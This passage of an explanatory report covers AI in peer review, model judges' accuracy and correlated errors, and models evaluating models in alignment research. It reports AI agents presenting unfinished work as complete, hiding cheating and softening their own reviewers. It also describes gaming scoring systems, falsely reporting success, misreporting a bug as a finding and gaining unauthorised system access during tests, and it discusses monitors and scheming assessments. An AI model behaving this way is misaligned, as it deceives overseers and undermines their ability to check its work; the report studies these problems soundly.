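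Human and AI reviewers also judged papers by different criteria. Human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32 percent more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviewers were 136 percent more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work and 84 percent more likely to discuss whether the method would work at a larger scale. GPT-4o identified these criteria in the reviews, so its errors could account for part of the difference.

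An analysis of earlier reviews partly contradicts this. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, up to 2025. AI-assisted reviews focused more on summary and surface clarity, and less on originality and whether others could replicate the work. The models were older, many of the reviews probably mixed human and AI text, and the team used a different program to label the sentences. Both analyses suggest that AI changes what reviews emphasize, but their results differ on whether it increases or reduces attention to clarity and reproducibility.

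In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's labels to measure how similar the 2026 reviews were. Fully AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. A random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58 percent of the time. AI reviews were longer, and among reviews of similar length the figure falls to about 54 percent. This modest difference could come partly from stock questions that suit any paper, such as how sensitive a method is to its settings. The result does not show that AI reviews of the same paper contain the same mistakes.

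Human scores also matched the conference's decisions more closely than AI scores did. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82 percent of the time, but a higher average AI score only 71 percent of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80 and 75 percent, so part of the gap arose because some papers had only one AI review. The decisions also don't show which papers were good. The researchers who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have discounted any that looked AI-written.

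### Papers rewritten to please an AI reviewer

AI reviews could also make papers more alike, if authors learn what an AI reviewer rewards. Baumann and colleagues tested this with 60 ICLR submissions. An AI reviewer assessed each paper, then GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote it to address the review. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the changes, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

Rewriting the papers with AI raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models. The papers' abstracts and introductions also became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.497 to 0.529. The team reports this increase for 6,903 pairs of papers, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs, so it is unclear which texts it compared.

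Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewriting models added 78 percent more hedging words, such as "may", than they removed, and 45 percent more words of emphasis, such as "robust". But when the team read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, it also found invented content, which is worse for a reviewer to reward than a certain style. One paper had gained a section of made-up accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem without a proof.

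The experiment shows only what authors could do, and it measured only the reactions of AI reviewers. Emi reports that at the actual conference, where most reviews had at least some human input, papers with more AI text received lower scores on average. This does not show that reviewers penalized AI text, because weaker papers may be the ones whose authors relied most on AI.

### Other explanations for the patterns

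People who adopt AI differ from those who do not, which probably explains much of AI's apparent benefit to careers. Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in their third year with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts up to that point. By the tenth year, the adopters received 24 percent more citations a year. In a similar comparison of scientists matched on earlier output, adopters published 10 percent more papers. These gaps are far smaller than the fivefold difference in citations and threefold difference in papers in the full data.

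The grant study compared each scientist with herself, which removes differences in talent and field but not changes in her circumstances. A scientist with a deadline in three days might choose a safe project and have AI draft the proposal. Pairing the ICLR reviews by paper did not control for differences between reviewers. A hurried reviewer could be more generous and also more likely to use AI, in which case AI would not have caused the higher score.

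Writing and research topics also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Kosch and colleagues found that papers at their conference became harder to read, but the shift in word choice began before any of the authors could have used language models. Vocabulary became more varied during the same period. Shared phrasing between papers began to rise in 2021, then returned to its historical level in 2026. Someone who looked only at the years around ChatGPT's release could easily have attributed all of these changes to AI. Bao and colleagues' analysis of 39 million abstracts calls for the same caution. The conference papers could also have become more alike in their ideas while their wording grew more varied, as the outputs of the Olmo models did after post-training.

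The boom in AI research could distort the results, since papers about AI might contain words that detectors associate with AI writing. Qian and colleagues removed AI-related terms from their word counts, and their main results held. The *Science* study excluded the core AI fields from its analysis of output to separate the effect of the tools from the growth of AI research.

Funding can draw scientists toward the same topics whether or not they use AI. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a topic's share of AI papers and how strongly funders favored AI work on it, so funding probably doesn't explain the concentration they observed. Funding is harder to rule out as an explanation for the results on grant proposals. The controls for year and field would account for a change across a whole field, but not for an agency's call for proposals on one narrow subject. Scientists who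 answer such a call will naturally write proposals similar to those of recent grantees, and may use AI to meet the deadline. NIH may also reward feasible, incremental projects more than NSF does, which could explain why AI involvement was associated with success only at NIH, although Qian and colleagues call this speculative.

Detection error is a particular concern in the grant study because both main measures come from the same abstract. The rewriting test showed that AI wording does not make a project look more typical, but the detector might wrongly flag words that typical projects use. The team could check this by running the detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT, where any high estimate of AI use would be a false alarm. If the abstracts with false alarms were also closer to the middle of funded work, detection error would explain at least part of the result.

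### What a causal study would need

A causal study would assign AI help at random and record how people used it instead of inferring use from word choice. NeurIPS is doing part of this in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Senior reviewers then rate the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in.

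This design can show whether AI improves a review, but independence is a property of the group of reviewers. To measure it, the organizers would need to randomize whole panels, giving the assistant to all four reviewers of some papers and to none of the reviewers of others. They would also need papers with known flaws, perhaps planted with the authors' consent, to see whether assisted panels missed more of the flaws entirely. Some reviewers assigned no AI would probably use it anyway, as participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, so the organizers should compare panels by what they were assigned, whether or not the reviewers complied.

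For grants, an agency or a group of universities could offer AI drafting help to randomly chosen applicants and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. It should measure how similar the proposals are to one another and to past grants. To reliably detect a shift of 5 percentile points, it would need about 1,050 proposals if the offer changed AI use by as much as the gap between low and high AI involvement in the *PNAS* study. If the offer changed AI use by half as much, it would need about 4,200 proposals, roughly as many as scientists at the study's two universities sent to NIH in five years.

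## How well models judge research, and whether they err together

AI probably wrote about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026. The harm this did depends on how often models judge papers correctly and on whether different models misjudge the same ones. Researchers can't measure either from conference records, so they have tested models on work that experts had already scored and on questions with known answers.

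### From a prompt to a score

A model judge is a language model that grades, ranks or reviews the output of people or other models. Its prompt usually contains the work, a rubric that sets out the criteria, and instructions on how to answer. In TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals that Anthropic published in August 2026, the prompt contains two proposals and the rubric that human researchers used. The model has to predict which proposal a particular researcher scored higher. It gives its reasons in about 100 words, then states the probability that the researcher scored the first one higher.

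The order of the proposals can affect a model's answer, so Baig and colleagues asked every question again with the order reversed. Suppose a model gives proposal A a 70 percent chance when A comes first and a 40 percent chance when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, so the model's choice is A, even though changing the order moved its estimate by 30 points. The worst model in TASTE shifted by 25 points on average.

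A judge can also score one piece of work at a time. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes a method in which researchers average the possible scores from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns a 70 percent probability to a 4 and 30 percent to a 3, the score is 3.7.

The last step is to compare the model's answers with human ones. For choices between two items, the usual measure is the share of pairs on which the model and a person agree, which would be about 50 percent if the model chose at random. People also disagree with one another, so the fair comparison is with how often two people agree. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase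 in Digital Labor Automation*.

### Choosing between safety proposals

Models did much worse on TASTE. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote TASTE's proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate the attacks that a model secretly working against its safeguards might devise. One of the proposals for it was to measure whether a model attacks its monitoring software more successfully after reading transcripts of its own earlier sessions inside that software.

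Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. On their scale, 1 meant an idea typical of a language model, 3 an idea at the level of a research trainee, and 5 an idea that an experienced full-time researcher might propose. They scored each proposal first alone, then again after discussing it with a partner.

Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 comparisons. They estimated how often another expert would agree with that researcher by using scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first. These scores matched the first researcher's preference 77 percent of the time.

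Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, scoring 60 percent at its highest reasoning effort and 48 percent at low effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 48 percent, although both were among the strongest models on general tests. With so few comparisons, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so only Fable 5's 60 percent was distinguishable from chance, and barely. The result is consistent with the weak agreement between model judges and the scientists who rated hypotheses for their own papers.

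The models seem to have had some of the information they needed. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, the models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But the same models gave novelty almost no weight when they chose the better proposal. They mostly chose the one they judged more important, and their judgments of importance correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.23 at most.

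The gap between 60 and 77 percent may partly reflect how the team built the test. Opus 4.6 filtered its own proposals before the researchers saw them, keeping those it rated highest, so the remaining differences may be ones that Opus 4.6, and models that judge as it does, have trouble detecting. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferred answers, so a model with good judgment could still score low if it disagreed with those two. The human estimate is also uncertain. It ranged from 70 to 82 percent when the team varied which comparisons it dropped, and it was 83 percent on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

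### What discussion did to the researchers' agreement

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. They agreed 68 percent of the time on judgments they had revised after discussion and were strongly confident in. Requiring a two-point gap in scores raised agreement further.

The rise from 53 to 68 percent combines the effects of confidence and discussion. Before discussion, agreement was already 59 percent among strongly confident judgments. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53 percent before discussion to 49 percent after it, so discussion did not bring the researchers closer together in general. It may have helped them recognize which of their judgments deserved confidence. It may also have had no effect, since the 59 and 68 percent come from only 70 and 58 comparisons, and chance could produce a difference of that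 size.

If the improvement is real, it may be because partners corrected each other's mistakes. In 17 percent of 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know of relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Fable 5 sorted the disagreements into these categories, so the figures depend on a model judge.

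The other explanation is conformity, in which a researcher gives way to a more senior or more persuasive partner. The design rules out the simplest form of conformity, because Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the other pair of researchers, who had not heard the conversation. Two partners who merely moved toward each other would have no reason to move closer to the other pair as well. Averaging the partners' original scores, which imitates such a compromise, gave only 57 percent agreement.

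But both pairs could have moved toward the same conventional view. The ten researchers came from two organizations in one small field, and a pair may settle on the argument that most people in the field already know. Agreement between the pairs would then rise without anyone becoming more accurate. A control group that spent the hour rereading the proposals alone would show how much of the improvement came from catching misreadings. Someone would have to carry out some of the proposals to learn whether the agreed judgments were right.

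### Whether models make the same mistakes

Models from rival companies shared at least one mistake on TASTE. The rubric excluded how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, because all the proposals answered well enough. In the 18 of 92 comparisons where both proposals responded to the same question, the models often based their choice on answer quality anyway. The table gives results for seven of the 19 models.

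| Model | All 92 pairs | 18 same-question pairs | Same 18 pairs, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 22% | 56% |

Sixteen of the 19 models, from eight developers, scored 36 percent or less on the same-question pairs, which means they mostly chose the proposal the researcher liked less. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent. A majority vote among all 19 would probably have been wrong on most of these pairs. When the team hid the question, 15 of the 16 improved, but only to between 36 and 56 percent. Hiding it removed a shared error but did not make the models good judges. The sample was only 18 pairs, but the pattern was consistent across developers.

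Models from three companies also shared biases when they marked student essays. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in June 2026 that a team led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash grade 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The models gave the same degree class as the experts only about half the time. All three marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, and gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences. Each model gave nearly the same mark when it graded an essay again, so regrading would not have exposed the error.

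To measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap, researchers have to allow for accuracy, because two good judges will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both judges get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. The result is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always get the same questions right and wrong.

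Suppose two models each label 1,000 claims as sound or unsound, and each labels 900 correctly. As with two human reviewers of that accuracy, expected agreement is 0.82. Suppose the models agree on 910 claims, with both right on 855 and both wrong on 55. Then k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When two judges are equally accurate, as here, k equals the correlation between their errors. The formula for the effective number of judgments then gives 2/(1 + 0.5), or about 1.33, so the second model adds about a third of an independent judgment.

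Error consistency counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only the model's first choice. If one model gives an option a 49 percent chance and another gives it 51 percent, CAPA counts them as nearly alike, even if they choose different answers.

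They calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. This may be partly because some wrong options are nearly right, so good models tend to choose them. The measure doesn't work when the only possible verdicts are sound and unsound, because two judges who are both wrong must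 have given the same answer.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which differ greatly from assessing a paper, and the models Goel and colleagues tested are now several generations old. The correlations they found therefore can't be used to estimate the correlation between two current models reviewing alignment research. But they give a reason to doubt that better models will judge more independently of each other.

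### When a model judges its own work

TASTE can't show whether models favor their own writing, because one model wrote every proposal. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, above equally good work from elsewhere. It is hard to test because researchers often can't tell whether two pieces of work are equally good. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's summary a 2, it may be biased, or its summary may be better. A fairer test would use work of known quality. For example, researchers could take math problems that the judge got wrong and compare how often it approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves another model's wrong answers.

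Goel and colleagues controlled for quality by using questions with known answers. They had nine models judge whether written answers by 39 models were correct, without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 51 percent. Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's own received higher marks than their accuracy justified. Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this, because models from different companies can also make similar mistakes.

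Shared errors can produce this bias even when the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Without an answer key, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own work than less capable ones, and were sometimes more biased.

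Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a preference of this kind in November 2026 when it gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a researcher who asked one of them to choose between its draft and hers could end up with the worse one.

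The models may have preferred their own work because they could not see what was wrong with it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of these tests in which GPT-6 Astra set an output length limit too low for the models it was evaluating. As a result, 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models. A judge that made the same error would approve the report no matter who had written it. The Center for AI Safety gives a similar example, a fake 3D image produced by GPT-5.5. A judge would have to open the project file and inspect the geometry to detect it, which a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do.

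Using a different model as the judge can help when the problem is specific to a model judging its own work. *Self-attribution bias* reports tests of monitors, which are models that check outputs for errors or danger. Monitors were scored on the chance that they rank a randomly chosen good output above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing. One monitor scored 0.99 on a fixed set of code from elsewhere but 0.89 on code it had just written. For most pairs of models, the bias was weaker when one judged the other's work.

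A model's preference for AI-written work can also be justified. In a Harvard study, GPT-5.5 favored Claude's feedback on manuscripts over reports by paid experts in 132 decided comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*. Former journal editors also favored the AI feedback, so at least part of its advantage was probably real, though GPT-5.5 might have favored Claude partly because the two models are similar.

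### What a second model's agreement is worth

Suppose our reviewer drafts her assessment with Claude, which concludes that the evidence supports the claim, and then asks ChatGPT to judge the ten papers. If the two models resemble the pair in the worked example, Claude's verdict alone has a 90 percent chance of being right, and ChatGPT's agreement raises that to 94 percent (855 out of 910). ChatGPT would catch 45 of every 100 mistakes Claude makes. If the models' errors were unrelated, agreement would raise the chance to 99 percent, and ChatGPT would catch 90 of every 100 mistakes.

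Agreement between models is even weaker evidence if they are poor judges of the question. Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE is 60 percent. If a second model with the same accuracy agreed with it, the chance of being right would rise from 60 to 69 percent with unrelated errors, but only to 63 percent if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. The 0.5 is only an assumption, and the true correlation could be higher or lower for any two models and any kind of paper.

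These figures also depend on ChatGPT reading the papers. If she gives it only her draft and asks whether the assessment is sound, it can check the reasoning but cannot detect that the draft omits the seventh paper's appendix. It may also approve arguments because it would have made the same ones. Its agreement then mainly shows that the draft is coherent.

She can learn more when the second model's assessment differs from the first's and includes a specific reason. If ChatGPT's reason is that the effect vanished when the experimenters reworded their questions, she can check the appendix. Once she has found the result there, it no longer matters how reliable ChatGPT is or how often it makes the same errors as Claude.

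## Alignment researchers who use models to evaluate models

Unlike the assistant our reviewer uses to read ten papers, a model used in alignment research can also be the thing being judged. Developers use models to test models, and sometimes use a model to help test itself. A weakness in the model could then affect both its behavior and the check on that behavior. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, and several concern one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so they show what can happen but not how common it is.

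### A model that helped debug its own tests

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and its results on safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the company's evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems because they were short of time. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system that measures it. The company thought the risk was small in this case because it believed models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

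The second reason may be partly circular, since some of that evidence could have come from tests the model had helped debug. But Anthropic also had other evidence, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute and two other outside groups.

Help from a model can distort a result even if the model has no hidden goals. Suppose a test sends 1,000 harmful requests, and the scoring script counts an empty reply as a refusal. If a server failure leaves 400 replies empty and the tested model complies with 60 of the other 600 requests, the script reports a compliance rate of 6 percent instead of 10. A model asked to fix the script might miss this error because nothing crashes, and if the same model analyzes the results, it may not check the 6 percent. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, but it reported no actual error of this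 kind.

The decision to release Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on opinion. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model was able to do an entry-level researcher's job if its benchmark scores were below a certain level, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that level. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could fully do the job, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful supporting software. If the errors in their judgments had a correlation of 0.5, the 16 answers would be as informative as about 1.9 independent ones. The 0.5 is only an assumption, but some correlation is plausible because they all worked for the company that built the model. As a partial safeguard, a separate internal team critiqued the capability assessment before the chief executive and another officer made the decision.

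### Too many transcripts for people to read

Developers also use models for evaluations that people could not finish in time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did.

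According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Careful reading of the other transcripts could not have revealed this incident, just as careful reading of a summary cannot reveal what was in an appendix it left out.

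Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, the same review would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

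Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment." If Claude found a gap in the argument, staff could check it themselves. Claude's approval would be worth much less, because the report assesses Claude models.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training process will tend to make the same errors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe a research system that raises this concern. Claude Opus 4.8 invents methods for making other models safer, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the code for rule violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then conducts and scores audits of the resulting models' behavior. If these Claude models share a mistaken idea of what honest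 behavior looks like, a method that trains the mistake into another model could pass every stage. Some of the system's benchmarks are scored by simple rules rather than models, which provides some protection.

### Two first-hand accounts

The most detailed account of AI agents misleading their users is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Redwood Research published in April 2026. Greenblatt had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects, often leaving agents to work unsupervised. When the results were hard to check with a program, the agents often left parts undone, presented the work as finished and played down its problems.

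In one case, Greenblatt had several agents work on the same problem, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach cheated, which made its results look much better. The model's summary did not flag this, so he wasted time having it refine the merged version. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately. A close reader could have worked out the problem from the summary, but busy researchers use summaries so that they don't have to read closely.

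Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. These reviewers were usually accurate in straightforward cases. But agents' write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, because runs in which agents cheated accomplished less but looked better. His evidence that people can be misled too is his own repeated experience of thinking a project was going well and later finding out it was not.

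Greenblatt is reporting his own experience, and he notes its limits. He pushed the models to the edge of their abilities on unusual tasks, and he expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with close supervision. He often couldn't tell whether a model was being misleading or had failed to understand, and he had not seen Claude tell a clear, obviously intentional lie.

His experience was much worse than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own measures and internal experience, and he suspects commercial incentives may also play a role. The two assessments cover different work, so both could be accurate. But because he based his opinion on his own projects, a flaw in Anthropic's tests would not have misled him in the same way.

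Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that within a year this behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer a main obstacle, on work of similar relative difficulty, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually gone. He thought it was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Choosing between research proposals, as in TASTE, is such a task. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so his examples may not describe current models.

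He also disclosed that Opus 4.6, one of the models he criticized, had helped him write the post more than AI usually does. His verdict was still harsh, but neither he nor his readers can know whether it would have been harsher without that help.

In the other account, a researcher who opposes using AI for core writing tasks describes a day when a group of academics met to plan a grant proposal in AI safety. The lead author began by presenting ten ideas from ChatGPT. The participants had expected to brainstorm, but they had to develop those ten, and people who suggested other ideas learned that the list was settled. By the end of the day, their document was almost the same as ChatGPT's first answer. The researcher found the ideas clichéd, several years out of date and too American for a European project, but the project won funding.

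If this account is accurate, the meeting produced roughly one judgment, which came from the model, despite the number of people in the room. But the account comes from one participant with a strong opinion about AI, and others cannot check it because the participant did not identify the meeting. Brainstorming might also have produced clichés. The funders may have seen merit that the researcher did not, or they may prefer typical proposals. Much of the harm came from the decision to close the list, which would have excluded other people's ideas even if the lead author had written all ten herself. ChatGPT made it easy to arrive with a complete list, and it could give other research groups a similar one.

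### How sound research could add up to a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues ask what would happen if researchers delegated most alignment work to AI agents. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps establish whether the next is safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research.

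Their argument starts from tasks that people find hard to check. Some tasks are easy to check even without precise criteria. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. But human judgment may be systematically wrong about how much a test of honesty reveals about a powerful model's behavior in the world. The weak initial agreement among researchers in TASTE shows that some alignment judgments are hard, but not that they are systematically wrong, because people who disagree may be making different errors, which would partly cancel out in a group. The argument depends on errors that most reviewers share, such as the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

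Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to win human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 90 percent of the errors they would catch and 10 percent of the rest, leaving 8 that they would catch and 18 that they would miss. The reports are much better, and even the number of hidden errors has fallen slightly, from 20. But a reviewer who finds 8 errors and assumes that she still catches four out of five will conclude that she missed only 2, when she missed 18.

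In this example, training makes reviewers overconfident without adding hidden errors. The number of hidden errors would rise if agents also learned to disguise bad work or produced far more of it. Ten times as many reports would contain 180 hidden errors. The evidence that agents disguise bad work is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. These tests show that models will misrepresent their work, but the figures include only cases the testers caught. Greenblatt's impression that models are improving faster at looking useful than at being useful supports the argument more directly, but he did not measure it.

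Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, though some are easy to fix once noticed. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

The last step is combining results. Papers that share an assumption, such as a theory of how models acquire their character, can all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen more with agents' work than with people's. There is good evidence that models' errors overlap, but less evidence that they overlap more than the errors of alignment researchers, who work in a small field and use many of the same methods. Testing this would require models and researchers to judge the same questions with known answers.

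Anthropic's August report shows how difficult it is to combine evidence. One of its main claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, training processes that staff designed to be adversarial, how the company trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Two of the supporting claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely," and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely."

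Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the four kinds of evidence had a 30 percent chance of missing such misalignment if it existed. If the misses were unrelated, the chance that all four would miss it would be 0.3^4, or about 0.8 percent. But if there were a 10 percent chance that a single mistaken assumption undermined all four, the chance that they would all miss it would be more than 10 percent. Anthropic may have allowed for such a shared weakness. It lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one kind of evidence.

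Correlated evidence makes an assessment overconfident only if the assessors underestimate the correlation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods engineers use to map dependencies between pieces of evidence when they argue that a system is safe, but those methods can't account for a dependency that nobody has noticed. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent chose the papers, everyone would depend on its choice.

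### Research that a computer can score

One reply is to give agents alignment problems on which a computer can measure success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment of this kind in April 2026. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. As a stand-in for that situation, the researchers had a small model label examples, often wrongly, and used the labels to train a larger model. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is

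performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent and a new method reaches 75 percent, the method scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, which worked a total of 800 hours and could invent new methods as well as tune existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test.

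When the researchers gave each of the nine agents its own loosely described research direction, the team kept its ideas varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score than a team without assigned directions. The second team soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured their variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working on each family. Nine agents in nine families would give 3.2 bits, while seven on self-training and two on one other family would give 0.8.

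This resembles Kitcher's solution for his chemists, with the researchers dividing the labor. They ran each version with one team of nine, so luck could have played a part. Assigning detailed ideas that Claude had generated in advance worked much worse, partly because those ideas also clustered around self-training.

The gains did not always carry over to new settings. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods, discovered on data about which chat replies people prefer, and applied them to mathematics and computer code. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough.

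An objective score also gave the agents something to game. Some changed one answer at a time, resubmitted the set and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On the coding task, agents were supposed to judge programs from the weak model's labels, but they ran the programs instead. The researchers caught these tricks but had not predicted them, which supports the concern that agents will go wrong in ways reviewers don't anticipate.

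In August, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents proposed ways to train a small model and tried to improve its scores on several benchmarks. In all ten cases, the model trained with the top method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not generalize when the agents worked with only one benchmark.

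The best agent methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck.

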